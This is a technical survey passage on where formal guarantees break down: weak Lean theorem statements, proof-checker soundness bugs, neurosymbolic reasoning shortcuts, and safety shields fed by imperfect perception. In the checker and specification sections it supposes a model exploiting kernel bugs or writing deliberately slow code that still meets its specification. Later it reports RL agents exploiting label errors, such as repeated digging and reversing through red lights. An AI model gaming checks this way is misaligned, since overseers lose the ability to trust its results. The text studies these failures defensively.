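Buzzard gives a clearer count for OpenAI's mathematics on the Xena blog. He reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases, again 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard thinks the company published before some of the formal versions were finished. The 13% measures missing statements, which are easy to find. Experts would have to read every file to measure how often the statements are subtly wrong.

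### Misstatements that the kernel catches, and ones it misses

Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers ℕ include 0, and both sides are 0 when a, b and c are all 0. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but the kernel will reject every attempted proof, and the failure may lead someone to the mistake.

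A misstatement that makes a theorem too weak can go unnoticed because it makes the proof easier. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built an example from Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis used this to replace the requirement that the primes add up to the even number with a weaker condition, which 3 and 3 satisfy for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. In a test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 and 3 added up to the right total only for 6. The example shows that such an error can pass the checks, but not how often one occurs by accident.

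OpenAI's formal theorem about Yang–Mills theory initially had an error of this kind. OpenAI gave its proof to a committee of five outside experts, and in early November Douglas and colleagues were comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Later that month, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's construction passed. Because a computer can check whether the proof is valid, they describe the hard question as "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

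Even reading a theorem's statement can take a lot of work. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He regards the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for errors that would make the theorem false. If a definition described the wrong group, for example, the list would probably omit a real one. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, so the proof is much poorer evidence against that error.

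Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package index, Reservoir, separates what people still have to read from the model's proof. People put the trusted statement in one file, the model puts its proof in another, and a list names the theorems to prove and the axioms the proof may use. The model then cannot change the statement or add an unlisted axiom undetected. Someone still has to get the first file right, and the experiments on reading rules suggest that people miss errors even in short rules.

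### The written proof and the checked proof

OpenAI's results usually consist of a paper and a Lean file, and readers may assume that the file confirms the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why it may not. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1:

```
wrong proof:           x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²
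correct factorisation: x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)²(x + 1)
```

At x = 0, the wrong formula gives −1 instead of 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot produced a correct proof with the correct factorisation, which Lean accepted. The theorem is true, but the user's original proof is still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. One estimate in the paper requires four more derivatives of a function than it controls, while the closest Lean lemma requires five and is therefore weaker. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result does not prevent experts from comparing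 a particular paper with its formal version.

This matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up, because they have an answer. It matters more to a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative estimate elsewhere, because that estimate has no formal support. OpenAI withdrew three papers from its first October release because of a sign error, and none of the three had any Lean code.

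### Assumptions about the surroundings

A verified program is guaranteed to meet its specification only if the proof's assumptions hold. Bursuc and colleagues cite the explosion of the first Ariane 5 rocket as a failure that testing did not prevent. The rocket reused guidance software from Ariane 4. A number for sideways speed, which had always been small enough on Ariane 4, became too large for the memory reserved for it, and the guidance system shut down.

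Formal verification would have helped, but perhaps not by itself, because a proof about the code cannot establish how fast the rocket will fly. The developers could have proved that the software never failed on Ariane 4 by assuming a limit on the rocket's sideways speed. That proof would have been valid, and the software would still have failed on Ariane 5. But the developers would have had to write down the assumption, so engineers could have compared it with the new rocket's path.

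Ordinary programs rest on assumptions too, for instance that the compiler translates the code correctly and the hardware works. These assumptions can be wrong even if the specification is correct.

### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple number sequence. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel failed to check the types of certain arguments that a definition did not use. A badly typed argument could make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. According to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026), the bug worked even with Comparator.

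The false proof also passed an older version of nanoda, an independent checker. nanoda did not have the bug in Lean's kernel, but the proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, which its developers had fixed a week earlier. Lean's developers wrote a fix for the kernel within an hour of the report.

In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, prefers an older design by Robin Milner, in which the programming language ensures that only the rules of inference can create a theorem. Such a system does not have to store large proof objects for a second checker. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed, and he compares carrying proof objects to towing a spare car that also breaks down. But two days after his post, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had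 found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Although these mistakes were found in a deliberate search for bugs, they show that a second checker can help.

Some errors lie outside the kernel. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a bug in how Lean handles text to make a nonsensical proof of the theorem show the usual signs of success. Ilunga's team had found the bug with GPT-5.6.

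Lean's developers have since applied formal proof to the checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. It checks all of Mathlib, Lean's library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. Mathematicians used con-leche to check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared.

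This still requires some trust. The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and con-leche runs on Lean's compiler and runtime. Because the same bug is unlikely to occur in two languages' compilers, the developers translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. De Moura says that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to very large projects, such as one Lean project with more than 50 million lines.

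The worst possibility is that a model exploits a bug in the checker because that is easier than finding a proof. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this without being asked. But models can clearly find such bugs, and training that rewards every accepted proof would also reward a successful exploit.

### How far the arrangement extends

Supporters believe that programs can be checked the way mathematical proofs are. Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, interviews de Moura about building a verified software stack, and Bursuc and colleagues imagine people writing only specifications while AI writes the programs. There is good evidence that this approach scales. A better generator can produce longer proofs for the same kernel to check, whereas a larger problem for ∂ILP requires more memory at every step of inference. Among the ways of combining neural networks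 with logic described so far, this is the only one that has scaled to the largest models.

Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because many famous conjectures had precise, widely understood statements long before any AI attempted them, and experts soon examine a suspicious proof. Even so, with famous physicists checking, the first Yang–Mills statement was too weak. For a company's payroll system, someone has to write the specification from scratch, and perhaps only a few colleagues will ever read it.

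Critics object that the check covers only what the model wrote. A proof that a program sorts correctly is no evidence about the model's aims or what it will do next. Supporters can reply that they do not need such evidence, because a model with bad aims can still write a good program. This is right for everything the specification covers, but a specification can define a sorted list completely without setting any limit on speed. A hostile model could then write a program that always sorts correctly but becomes extremely slow on inputs the model has chosen. Because a hostile model would look for such weaknesses, which an incompetent one would leave only by accident, people need a more complete specification when they trust the model less.

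Many tasks people give language models also lack a formal specification. If an agent negotiates a contract, a verifier can confirm that the price stays below a stated limit, but it can't confirm that the contract is good until someone defines what a good contract is.

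## Concepts learned wrongly behind correct answers

The specification of a sorting program mentions only numbers and their order, which have exact definitions. But applying a traffic rule about pedestrians requires first deciding whether a camera image shows a pedestrian. In many neurosymbolic systems, a neural network makes that decision, and it often learns to without any images labelled "pedestrian".

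### Training on final answers

Labelling every object in thousands of images is expensive, so developers often label only the final answer. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate the consequences with a car that has to learn when to stop. A network looks at an image and gives a probability to each concept, which is a predicate that the network judges from raw data. Fixed logic then applies two rules:

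```
stop ← pedestrian
stop ← red_light
```

The training data record only whether the car should stop. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, but the half-trained network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2 and "red light" 0.9. If the logic treats the two as independent, then:

```
probability of stop = 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.92
```

Stopping is correct, so training pushes this number towards 1. The error flows back through the logic to the network, as it flows back to the rule weights in ∂ILP. Raising "pedestrian" by 0.01 would add 0.001 to the result, while raising "red light" by the same amount would add 0.008. Training therefore pushes the network more strongly to reinforce its mistake than to correct it.

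The network may learn to report a red light whenever it sees either a red light or a pedestrian, and the car will still stop every time it should. This is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of meanings to learned concepts that still yields correct final answers. It is a failure of symbol grounding, which means tying a symbol to what it should denote in raw data or the world.

### Two bits and four ways to read them

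A smaller example shows when shortcuts are possible. The system receives images of handwritten 0s and 1s in pairs, and a network reads each image separately. The network can map true bits to predicted bits in four ways. The table shows which of these mappings fit the labels when all four pairs of bits occur in training.

| 0 read as | 1 read as | Label: "exactly one of the two is 1" | Label: the sum |
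|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Fits | Fits |
| 1 | 0 | Fits | Wrong for 0, 0 and 1, 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Wrong for 0, 1 and 1, 0 | Right only for 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Wrong for 0, 1 and 1, 0 | Right only for 1, 1 |

Reversing both bits does not change whether they differ, so the reversed mapping fits every label in the first task. More data cannot help, because the training set already contains every possible pair. Training on the sum rules out the reversed mapping, because that mapping would read two 0s as two 1s and give 2 instead of 0. But if every training pair had one 0 and one 1, the sum would always be 1 and the reversed mapping would fit again.

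A network that reads both images together can learn more mappings, because it can turn each pair into any pair. Of the 256 possible mappings, 16 fit "exactly one" and four fit the sum.

### Counting the mappings that fit

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned this into a general result. Let g be a combination of true concepts, and let m(g) be the combination that the network predicts instead. A mapping m fits if:

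```
logic(m(g)) = logic(g)   for every g in the training data
```

One mapping that fits is the correct one, and all the others are shortcuts. If every combination occurs in training and the network reads all the concepts together, the count has a simple form:

```
number of fitting mappings = product of n^n over all answers
```

Here n is the number of concept combinations that lead to a given answer. For "exactly one", two pairs lead to each answer, which gives 2² × 2² = 16. Marconato and colleagues derive a formula that gives about 10^903 for a driving dataset with 21 concepts.

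The result assumes that each input determines its concepts and that the concepts determine one answer. Under these assumptions, it depends on the rules and the data, so switching to another neurosymbolic architecture does not remove these shortcuts. The overview by Marconato and colleagues also gives the converse: if only the correct mapping fits, a system based on probabilistic logic that predicts the answers perfectly must have learned the right concepts.

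Developers can count the mappings before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a set of tasks prone to shortcuts, and a program that does this count. With three bits, the program found 6 mappings for "all three are 1" and 24 for "an odd number are 1". The second rule has more symmetry, because its answer stays the same when any two bits are flipped as well as when the bits are reordered. With a single training example, the count for the second rule rose from 24 to 192. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) also traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The stopping rules have such a symmetry, since swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves them unchanged.

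### Correct sums from ten wrong digits

The count shows which shortcuts are possible, but not whether networks learn them in training. Marconato and colleagues tested this with DeepProbLog, logic tensor networks (which use fuzzy logic) and the semantic loss (a penalty for predictions that break the rules). The task was to add two handwritten digits, with all 100 pairs in the training data. When the network read both images together, 83% to 100% of the runs with nearly perfect answers had learned a shortcut. None had when it read each image separately, because it must then give two copies of the same digit the same value, which has to be half their sum.

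Reading the images separately was not enough when pairs were missing. In a second task, the training data contained only these sums, in either order:

```
0 + 6 = 6    2 + 8 = 10    4 + 6 = 10    4 + 8 = 12
1 + 5 = 6    3 + 7 = 10    1 + 9 = 10    3 + 9 = 12
```

The following mapping gets every sum right and every digit wrong:

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
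| Read as | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

For example, 4 + 8 becomes 7 + 5. Dozens of other mappings fit. In the runs that Marconato and colleagues illustrate, DeepProbLog and the logic tensor network each learned one that used only three digits. Such a system fails on new pairs. With the mapping above, it would calculate 2 + 3 as 10.

The next table compares F1 scores, in percent, for answers and concepts. The first two tasks come from Marconato and colleagues and the last two from rsbench. In the shapes task, the system decides whether pictures of coloured shapes follow the same pattern.

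| Task | System | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of even or odd digits | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| | Logic tensor network | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Real driving images | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Shapes and colours | DeepProbLog | 87 | 25 |
| | Logic tensor network | 77 | 35 |
| Simulated driving | DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 |
| | Logic tensor network | 82 | 46 |

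Shortcuts explain only part of the low concept scores. On the real driving images, even a network trained directly on labels for all 21 concepts scored only 60.3, so some concepts are hard to recognise there. The gap of about 21 points between 39.4 and 60.3 is a better estimate of how much training on answers alone lowered the score.

Someone who needs only correct answers, under the same rules and on similar data, can reasonably ignore wrongly learned concepts. The overview by Marconato and colleagues makes the same point and adds that the answers still obey the rules. But these concepts can lead to wrong answers when the rules change. Bortolotti and colleagues turned their simulated car into an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, so one that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would drive at them. DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 80 to 62, and the logic tensor network's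 fell from 82 to 72.

### Shortcuts and attacks

A shortcut may also make a system easier to fool. Richards and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared ordinary neural networks with systems built in Scallop, which keeps only the most probable proofs. One task, Pathfinder, is to decide whether a dashed path connects two dots. The Scallop system predicts 1,024 facts about where the dots are and 1,984 about which neighbouring points are connected, then uses these facts to reason about the path.

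Richards and colleagues plotted these facts and found that the network produced almost the same pattern for every image, switching a single dot on or off to signal its answer instead of tracing paths. They then attacked both kinds of system with tiny changes to the pixels. "Accuracy destroyed" is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removed.

| System | Accuracy | Accuracy destroyed |
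|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Scallop, one proof kept | 72.7% | 97.1% |
| Scallop, three proofs kept | 73.4% | 99.0% |

Richards and colleagues connect the vulnerability to the shortcut, which is plausible because an attacker only has to flip one dot. But their comparison does not show that the shortcut is the cause. Scallop systems were also easier to attack than neural networks when classifying leaves and spoken words, where the researchers report no shortcut. On digit tasks, the Scallop systems were harder to attack. When counting the 3s and 4s among five images, for example, the attack reduced their accuracy by 7% to 9% and the neural network's by 31%.

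The episode also shows an advantage of intermediate concepts, since anyone who looked at the plots could see that the dots were in the wrong places. The ordinary network had nothing comparable to plot. Spotting such errors is harder for concepts that nobody can draw.

### Concepts that carry extra information

Concept bottleneck models use concept labels from the start. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes them as an encoder that predicts a list of labelled concepts and a classifier that predicts the answer from those concepts. A person who sees the concepts should therefore see everything the answer depends on.

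However, the encoder usually passes on continuous numbers, which can carry more information than the concept itself. Suppose a model that identifies birds gives "red wings" a value of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another. A reader takes both to mean "yes", but the classifier can learn to tell the species apart from the difference. This is called concept leakage, and it can raise accuracy, especially if the concept list omits something important, but the listed concepts then no longer explain the answer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that leakage also makes it harder to intervene, for instance by correcting a concept by hand.

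Measures of leakage compare predicted concepts with true ones. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes extra information about the answer from extra information about other concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both in four designs, with one training run each. For extra information about the answer, the standard design scored 0.052, and two more elaborate ones scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't prove that the concepts explain the answer.

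Another test is to shuffle the concepts and see whether accuracy falls to chance, as it should if the model relies on their meaning. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports no sign of leakage in its new model, but strong leakage through the continuous values of an earlier one, LF-CBM. Rounding each concept's value to yes or no removes the extra decimals, but it also discards the model's uncertainty about the concept.

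### Remedies and their costs

According to Bortolotti and colleagues, labelling the concepts is the only general and certain way to avoid reasoning shortcuts. On the real driving images, labelling raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 and lowered its answer score from 71.4 to 68.2. The labels also have to be good. For left turns, annotators had marked the relevant concepts as absent in many images, and the labels did not prevent a shortcut.

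Labelling only a few concepts takes less work, but it is less reliable than the theory suggests. In the task with even and odd sums, labels for 4 and 9 should be enough. If the network reads 4 correctly, then 4 + 6 = 10 determines 6, and the other even digits follow. Marconato and colleagues tested these labels alone and with two additions. These were an entropy term, which encourages the network to use all the digits equally often, and reconstruction, which requires a second network to redraw the image from the predicted concepts and some information about handwriting style. The table gives concept F1 scores.

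| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Labels, entropy and reconstruction | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The labels alone allowed only one correct solution, but gradient descent did not find it. No combination worked well for the semantic loss, probably because that system uses a separate neural layer to predict its answers.

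Reconstruction prevents the network from merging different inputs, because the network could not redraw both from the same concepts. For the two bits read together, this reduces the number of mappings that fit from 16 to four. Reconstruction cannot prevent a swap, since reversed bits contain as much information as correct ones. Redrawing a street scene is also much harder than redrawing a digit.

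Training on several tasks at once can rule out swaps. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on the sums 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3. A shortcut that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 gets all three sums right. It fails on products, because it turns 0 × 2 into 1 × 1. Learning sums and products together raised the concept scores of all three systems from about zero to at least 98. Products of digits are easy to compute, but for driving someone would have to find a second task that depends on the same concepts and distinguishes between them.

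Uncertainty estimates instead reveal the ambiguity without resolving it. In the "exactly one" task, a developer could combine several models that use different mappings. The models would agree on every answer but disagree about every bit, which shows that the labels do not settle what the bits mean. The developer could then prioritise those concepts for labelling. A single DeepProbLog model cannot represent this uncertainty because it predicts each bit independently. If it gave each bit a 50% chance of being 1, its answer would also be no better than chance.

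Some recent work compares each image with labelled prototypes. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes such an architecture, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit to choose between mappings that fit the answers equally well. One example may be enough for a digit but may not be for pedestrians, who vary much more in appearance.

### Concepts from pretrained models

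Pretrained vision-language models offer another way to avoid shortcuts, because they have already learned from captions what "pedestrian" usually refers to. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) argues for using large pretrained models instead of training a network through the logic. Leaving the pretrained model unchanged removes this cause of shortcuts, since the answer labels cannot distort its concepts, but if developers fine-tune it on answers alone, all the wrong mappings that fit the answers become possible again.

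Bortolotti and colleagues trained networks on answers, using image features from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. The networks scored 99 for answers and 32 for concepts on the shapes task, and 90 and 43 on simulated driving. The concept scores come from a separate method that reads concepts out of the network and adds noise, so they do not measure how well CLIP itself names objects. When the ambulance rules applied, the CLIP-based network's score fell least, from 90 to 81. Current models recognise objects far better than CLIP, so the low scores are weak evidence about them.

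Recognizing concepts more accurately does not prevent leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concepts can carry unintended information about the answer. LF-CBM, which gets its concepts with help from CLIP, leaked strongly in the shuffling test.

### Auditing a correct rule

A car whose program applies the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" may stop for a pedestrian but report a red light as the reason. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the rule, and the program applies it exactly, so there is no discretization gap or fidelity problem.

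A formal proof can inherit the error. To prove that the ambulance never drives on when a pedestrian is present, a verifier needs a formal definition of "pedestrian", and in neurosymbolic verification a trained network supplies it. If that network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the condition "a pedestrian is present" is never true. The proof then succeeds because there are no cases to check, and the ambulance can still hit people.

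More tests of the same kind on the car's actions will not reveal this, because all the actions are correct. The auditor needs images with concept labels, even if only for testing, and has to compare the labels with what the network reports. If pedestrians and red lights always appear together in the test images, a network that reports both concepts whenever it sees either will pass, so the test must include images of each without the other.

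## Guarantees that depend on a learned labelling function

A network that has learned the intended meaning of "pedestrian" will still sometimes miss one. This matters for formal methods that control how a machine acts, because their rules depend on a labelling function. This component takes the raw state of the world, or a sensor reading of it, and returns the set of symbols that are true:

```
L(camera image) = {pedestrian, red_light}
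```

Any symbol missing from the labelling function's output set counts as false. A programmer can compute the labels from a simulator's own variables, but on a real road a neural network usually has to estimate them.

### A shield for three squares

A shield is a program that blocks any action that could lead an agent to break a rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to agents that learn by trial and error. Its rules are written in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. One test rule forbids a robot to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row.

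A grid world with three squares in a row is enough to show how the method works. Square A is plain floor, and B and C have bombs. The robot starts on A and can move left, stay or move right, and moving into a wall leaves it where it is. A turnstile between A and B sometimes fails to let the robot in, but always lets it out. The shield is built in five steps:

1. Turn the rule into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. This one counts how many steps in a row the robot has spent on bombs, and fails at three.
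2. Write a second automaton, called the abstraction, that lists everything the environment could do after each action. Moving right from A can lead to B or leave the robot on A.
3. Combine the two into a game. Each position in the game is a square and a count. The agent chooses the actions, and the environment chooses among the possible results.
4. Remove every position from which the environment can force a failure, and repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
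5. Allow an action only if all its possible results are among the remaining positions.

| Square and count | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| B, 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| B, 2 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

The fourth step removes "C, 2", because every action there leads to a third step on a bomb. Moving from B to C does not itself break the rule, but the robot could not get out in time. Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example with a 100-litre water tank. Their shield blocks the inlet valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because once opened, it must stay open for three seconds, and up to two litres may flow in each second.

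### What the proof assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the sequence of labels and actions always obeys the rule, that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action, and that it blocks no more than it has to. The proof needs several conditions, some of them implicit:

- The rule is a safety rule, so any violation shows up after a finite number of steps.
- The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.
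- The abstraction includes everything the environment can do.
- The agent starts from a position where it can avoid failure.
- The shield stays switched on, and the environment carries out the actions it passes on.

They also assume that the learner can see the shield's state, which it needs for finding the best policy but not for safety.

The proof is about labels, so the robot obeys the rule only if the labels are correct. They were correct in the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, who built shields for grids of up to 15 by 9 squares in two seconds or less. The shielded robots broke no rules. In a test on the Atari game Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield got its inputs directly from the simulator.

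Now suppose a camera and a network supply the labels in the three-square world. The robot passes through the turnstile onto B, but the network labels the square A. The label would be the same if the turnstile had failed, so the shield can't detect the error. Its position stays at "A, 0", and it allows another move to the right. The robot is then on C, on its second step on a bomb, and every action breaks the rule.

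A label that contradicts the abstraction can do even more damage. If the network outputs C immediately after A, this counts as a win for the agent in the game, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. In the water tank example, Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such positions into a "paradise state", from which the agent cannot lose. A shield in that state no longer blocks anything. Developers could easily change this so that an impossible label stops the robot, but that would not help with plausible errors such as the first one.

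### How small error rates add up

If each label has a probability p of being wrong and the errors are independent, then:

```
chance of at least one wrong label in n steps = 1 − (1 − p)^n
with p = 0.001 and n = 1,000:  1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63
```

An error rate of 0.1% gives a 63% chance of at least one wrong label in 1,000 steps. Many wrong labels do no harm, because the agent would have acted safely anyway, but the proof no longer rules out a violation. Reducing that 63% chance to 1% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent test images without a single error.

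Errors often come in clusters. If low sun hides a pedestrian in one video frame, it will probably hide them in the next. Clustering makes a journey without any errors more likely, because the same number of errors falls on fewer journeys. But it also makes repeated observations less useful. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.1%, a network would miss a pedestrian in all three of three given frames once in a billion times. If low sun made the three errors always occur together, the network would miss the pedestrian in all three frames once in a thousand times.

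### Reward machines and agents that exploit errors

A reward machine is an automaton that uses symbols to track an agent's progress on a task. Suppose a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office. The machine starts in state 0, moves to state 1 when "coffee" becomes true, and gives a reward when "office" becomes true in state 1. The robot's location alone cannot determine the reward, because reaching the office counts only after the robot has fetched the coffee. A wrong "coffee" label puts the machine in the wrong state, where it may stay.

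One remedy is to track a probability for each state of the machine. If a sensor gives "coffee" a probability of 0.65, the machine is in state 1 with probability 0.65 and in state 0 with probability 0.35. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, show how this can go wrong. Their example is a mining robot that cannot tell gold from worthless pyrite and gives one square a 30% chance of containing gold. If the program treats each dig as independent evidence, its belief that the robot has found gold grows with the number of digs, k:

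```
belief after k digs = 1 − 0.7^k
k = 1: 0.30     k = 2: 0.51     k = 10: 0.97
```

The true chance stays at 30%, because the square either contains gold or doesn't. In the experiments, agents that used this method learned to dig in the same square repeatedly. In a simulated house, they often stayed in the hallway while their belief that the kitchen was clean kept rising.

Accepting the network's most likely label also caused failures. In a driving task, agents with such labels often ran red lights in reverse. Their camera faced forwards, so they could not see the light's colour as they backed through the junction, and the labels could not express that uncertainty. A shortage of relevant data does not explain the failure, because Li and colleagues kept retraining the labelling network on the agents' own driving. An average error rate can also be misleading here, because ordinary drivers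 rarely reverse through junctions. A test on ordinary driving would barely measure this weakness, but an agent rewarded for speed may exploit it on every trip.

Li and colleagues got much better results by training a network to predict the reward machine's state from everything the agent had observed so far. In all four test environments, agents with this network did about as well as agents that saw the true labels. Li and colleagues also prove that when parts of the environment are hidden, this method can produce correct beliefs with an ideal network, whereas the two simpler methods sometimes cannot. The proof does not show that training will produce such a network. In the three larger environments, training used 2,000 episodes labelled with the true states. Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare in real tasks to learn from.

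Pretrained models could reduce the need for labelled data. In the driving task, GPT-4o labelled images almost as effectively as a network trained for the purpose, but Li and colleagues tested it only with the two simpler methods.

Noise causes a further problem if the agent also has to learn the reward machine. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, tested this with simulated sensors at confidence levels of 100%, 90% and 80%. An earlier method that accepts every label did well on the grid tasks with perfect sensors. With noisy sensors it did much worse and never learned to visit four places in order. The paper's method gives more weight to label sequences that are more likely to be right. On most tasks it eventually did about as well as an agent with a correct, handwritten reward machine.

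However, at 80% confidence its performance began to fall when the task had four places to visit and dropped drastically at five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of seeing a successful example without errors falls exponentially with the length of the task. For instance, if each detection has an independent 80% chance of being correct, three in a row are all correct 51% of the time, and five only 33%.

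A correct reward machine cannot make up for poor labels. When Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, the average F1 scores for individual symbols ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, and even the agent with the handwritten machine performed below its best. All these experiments measured average rewards in small simulated worlds. Neither group proved a limit on how often an agent breaks a rule.

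### Shields that allow for uncertainty

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes shields that allow actions with a small risk of a safety violation instead of blocking every action that might lead to one. In Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse with robots, agents with these shields broke fewer safety rules than agents without them. The method accounts for uncertainty about the results of an action, but assumes that the agent knows the current state.

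Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove what such a shield can guarantee over a whole run. Suppose it blocks every action whose risk is above a limit r, where the risk is the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps even if all later actions are as safe as possible. Then:

```
chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps ≤ 1 − (1 − r)^n
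```

The theorem requires perfect perception, a safe starting state, and an agent that always has a permitted action. The bound also weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. At the strictest limit in the paper's experiments, a 10% risk per action, the bound on the total risk is 96% after 30 steps.

To deal with imperfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction, which makes the network return a set of possible states instead of a single one. A developer uses images with known states, held out from training, to set the cut-off for including a state, so that the set contains the true state in, say, 95% of new cases. The shield then allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

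The 95% figure is an average, so if 5% of images are foggy, the network can leave the true state out of the set for every foggy image and still meet the target. The figure also holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, but the shield changes which states the system visits, so the images it receives will differ. For this reason, although the paper's abstract describes the result as "local safety", Scarbro and colleagues leave proving that property to future work, along with any bound on a whole run with imperfect perception.

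The method was tested on a simulated aircraft that had to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The test used 5,500 images and only 15 states. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99.5% made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway but more likely to get stuck.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a bound that allows for imperfect perception. They measure the network's errors separately for each true state, so the error rates stay valid even if the controller visits some states more often than before. They calculate a confidence interval for each rate from the labelled data, and the shield then computes the full range of beliefs consistent with those intervals.

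For example, suppose an action is safe only in state 1, and the current belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network now gives a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. Bayes' rule gives the new range:

```
lowest belief  = 0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54
highest belief = 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.87
```

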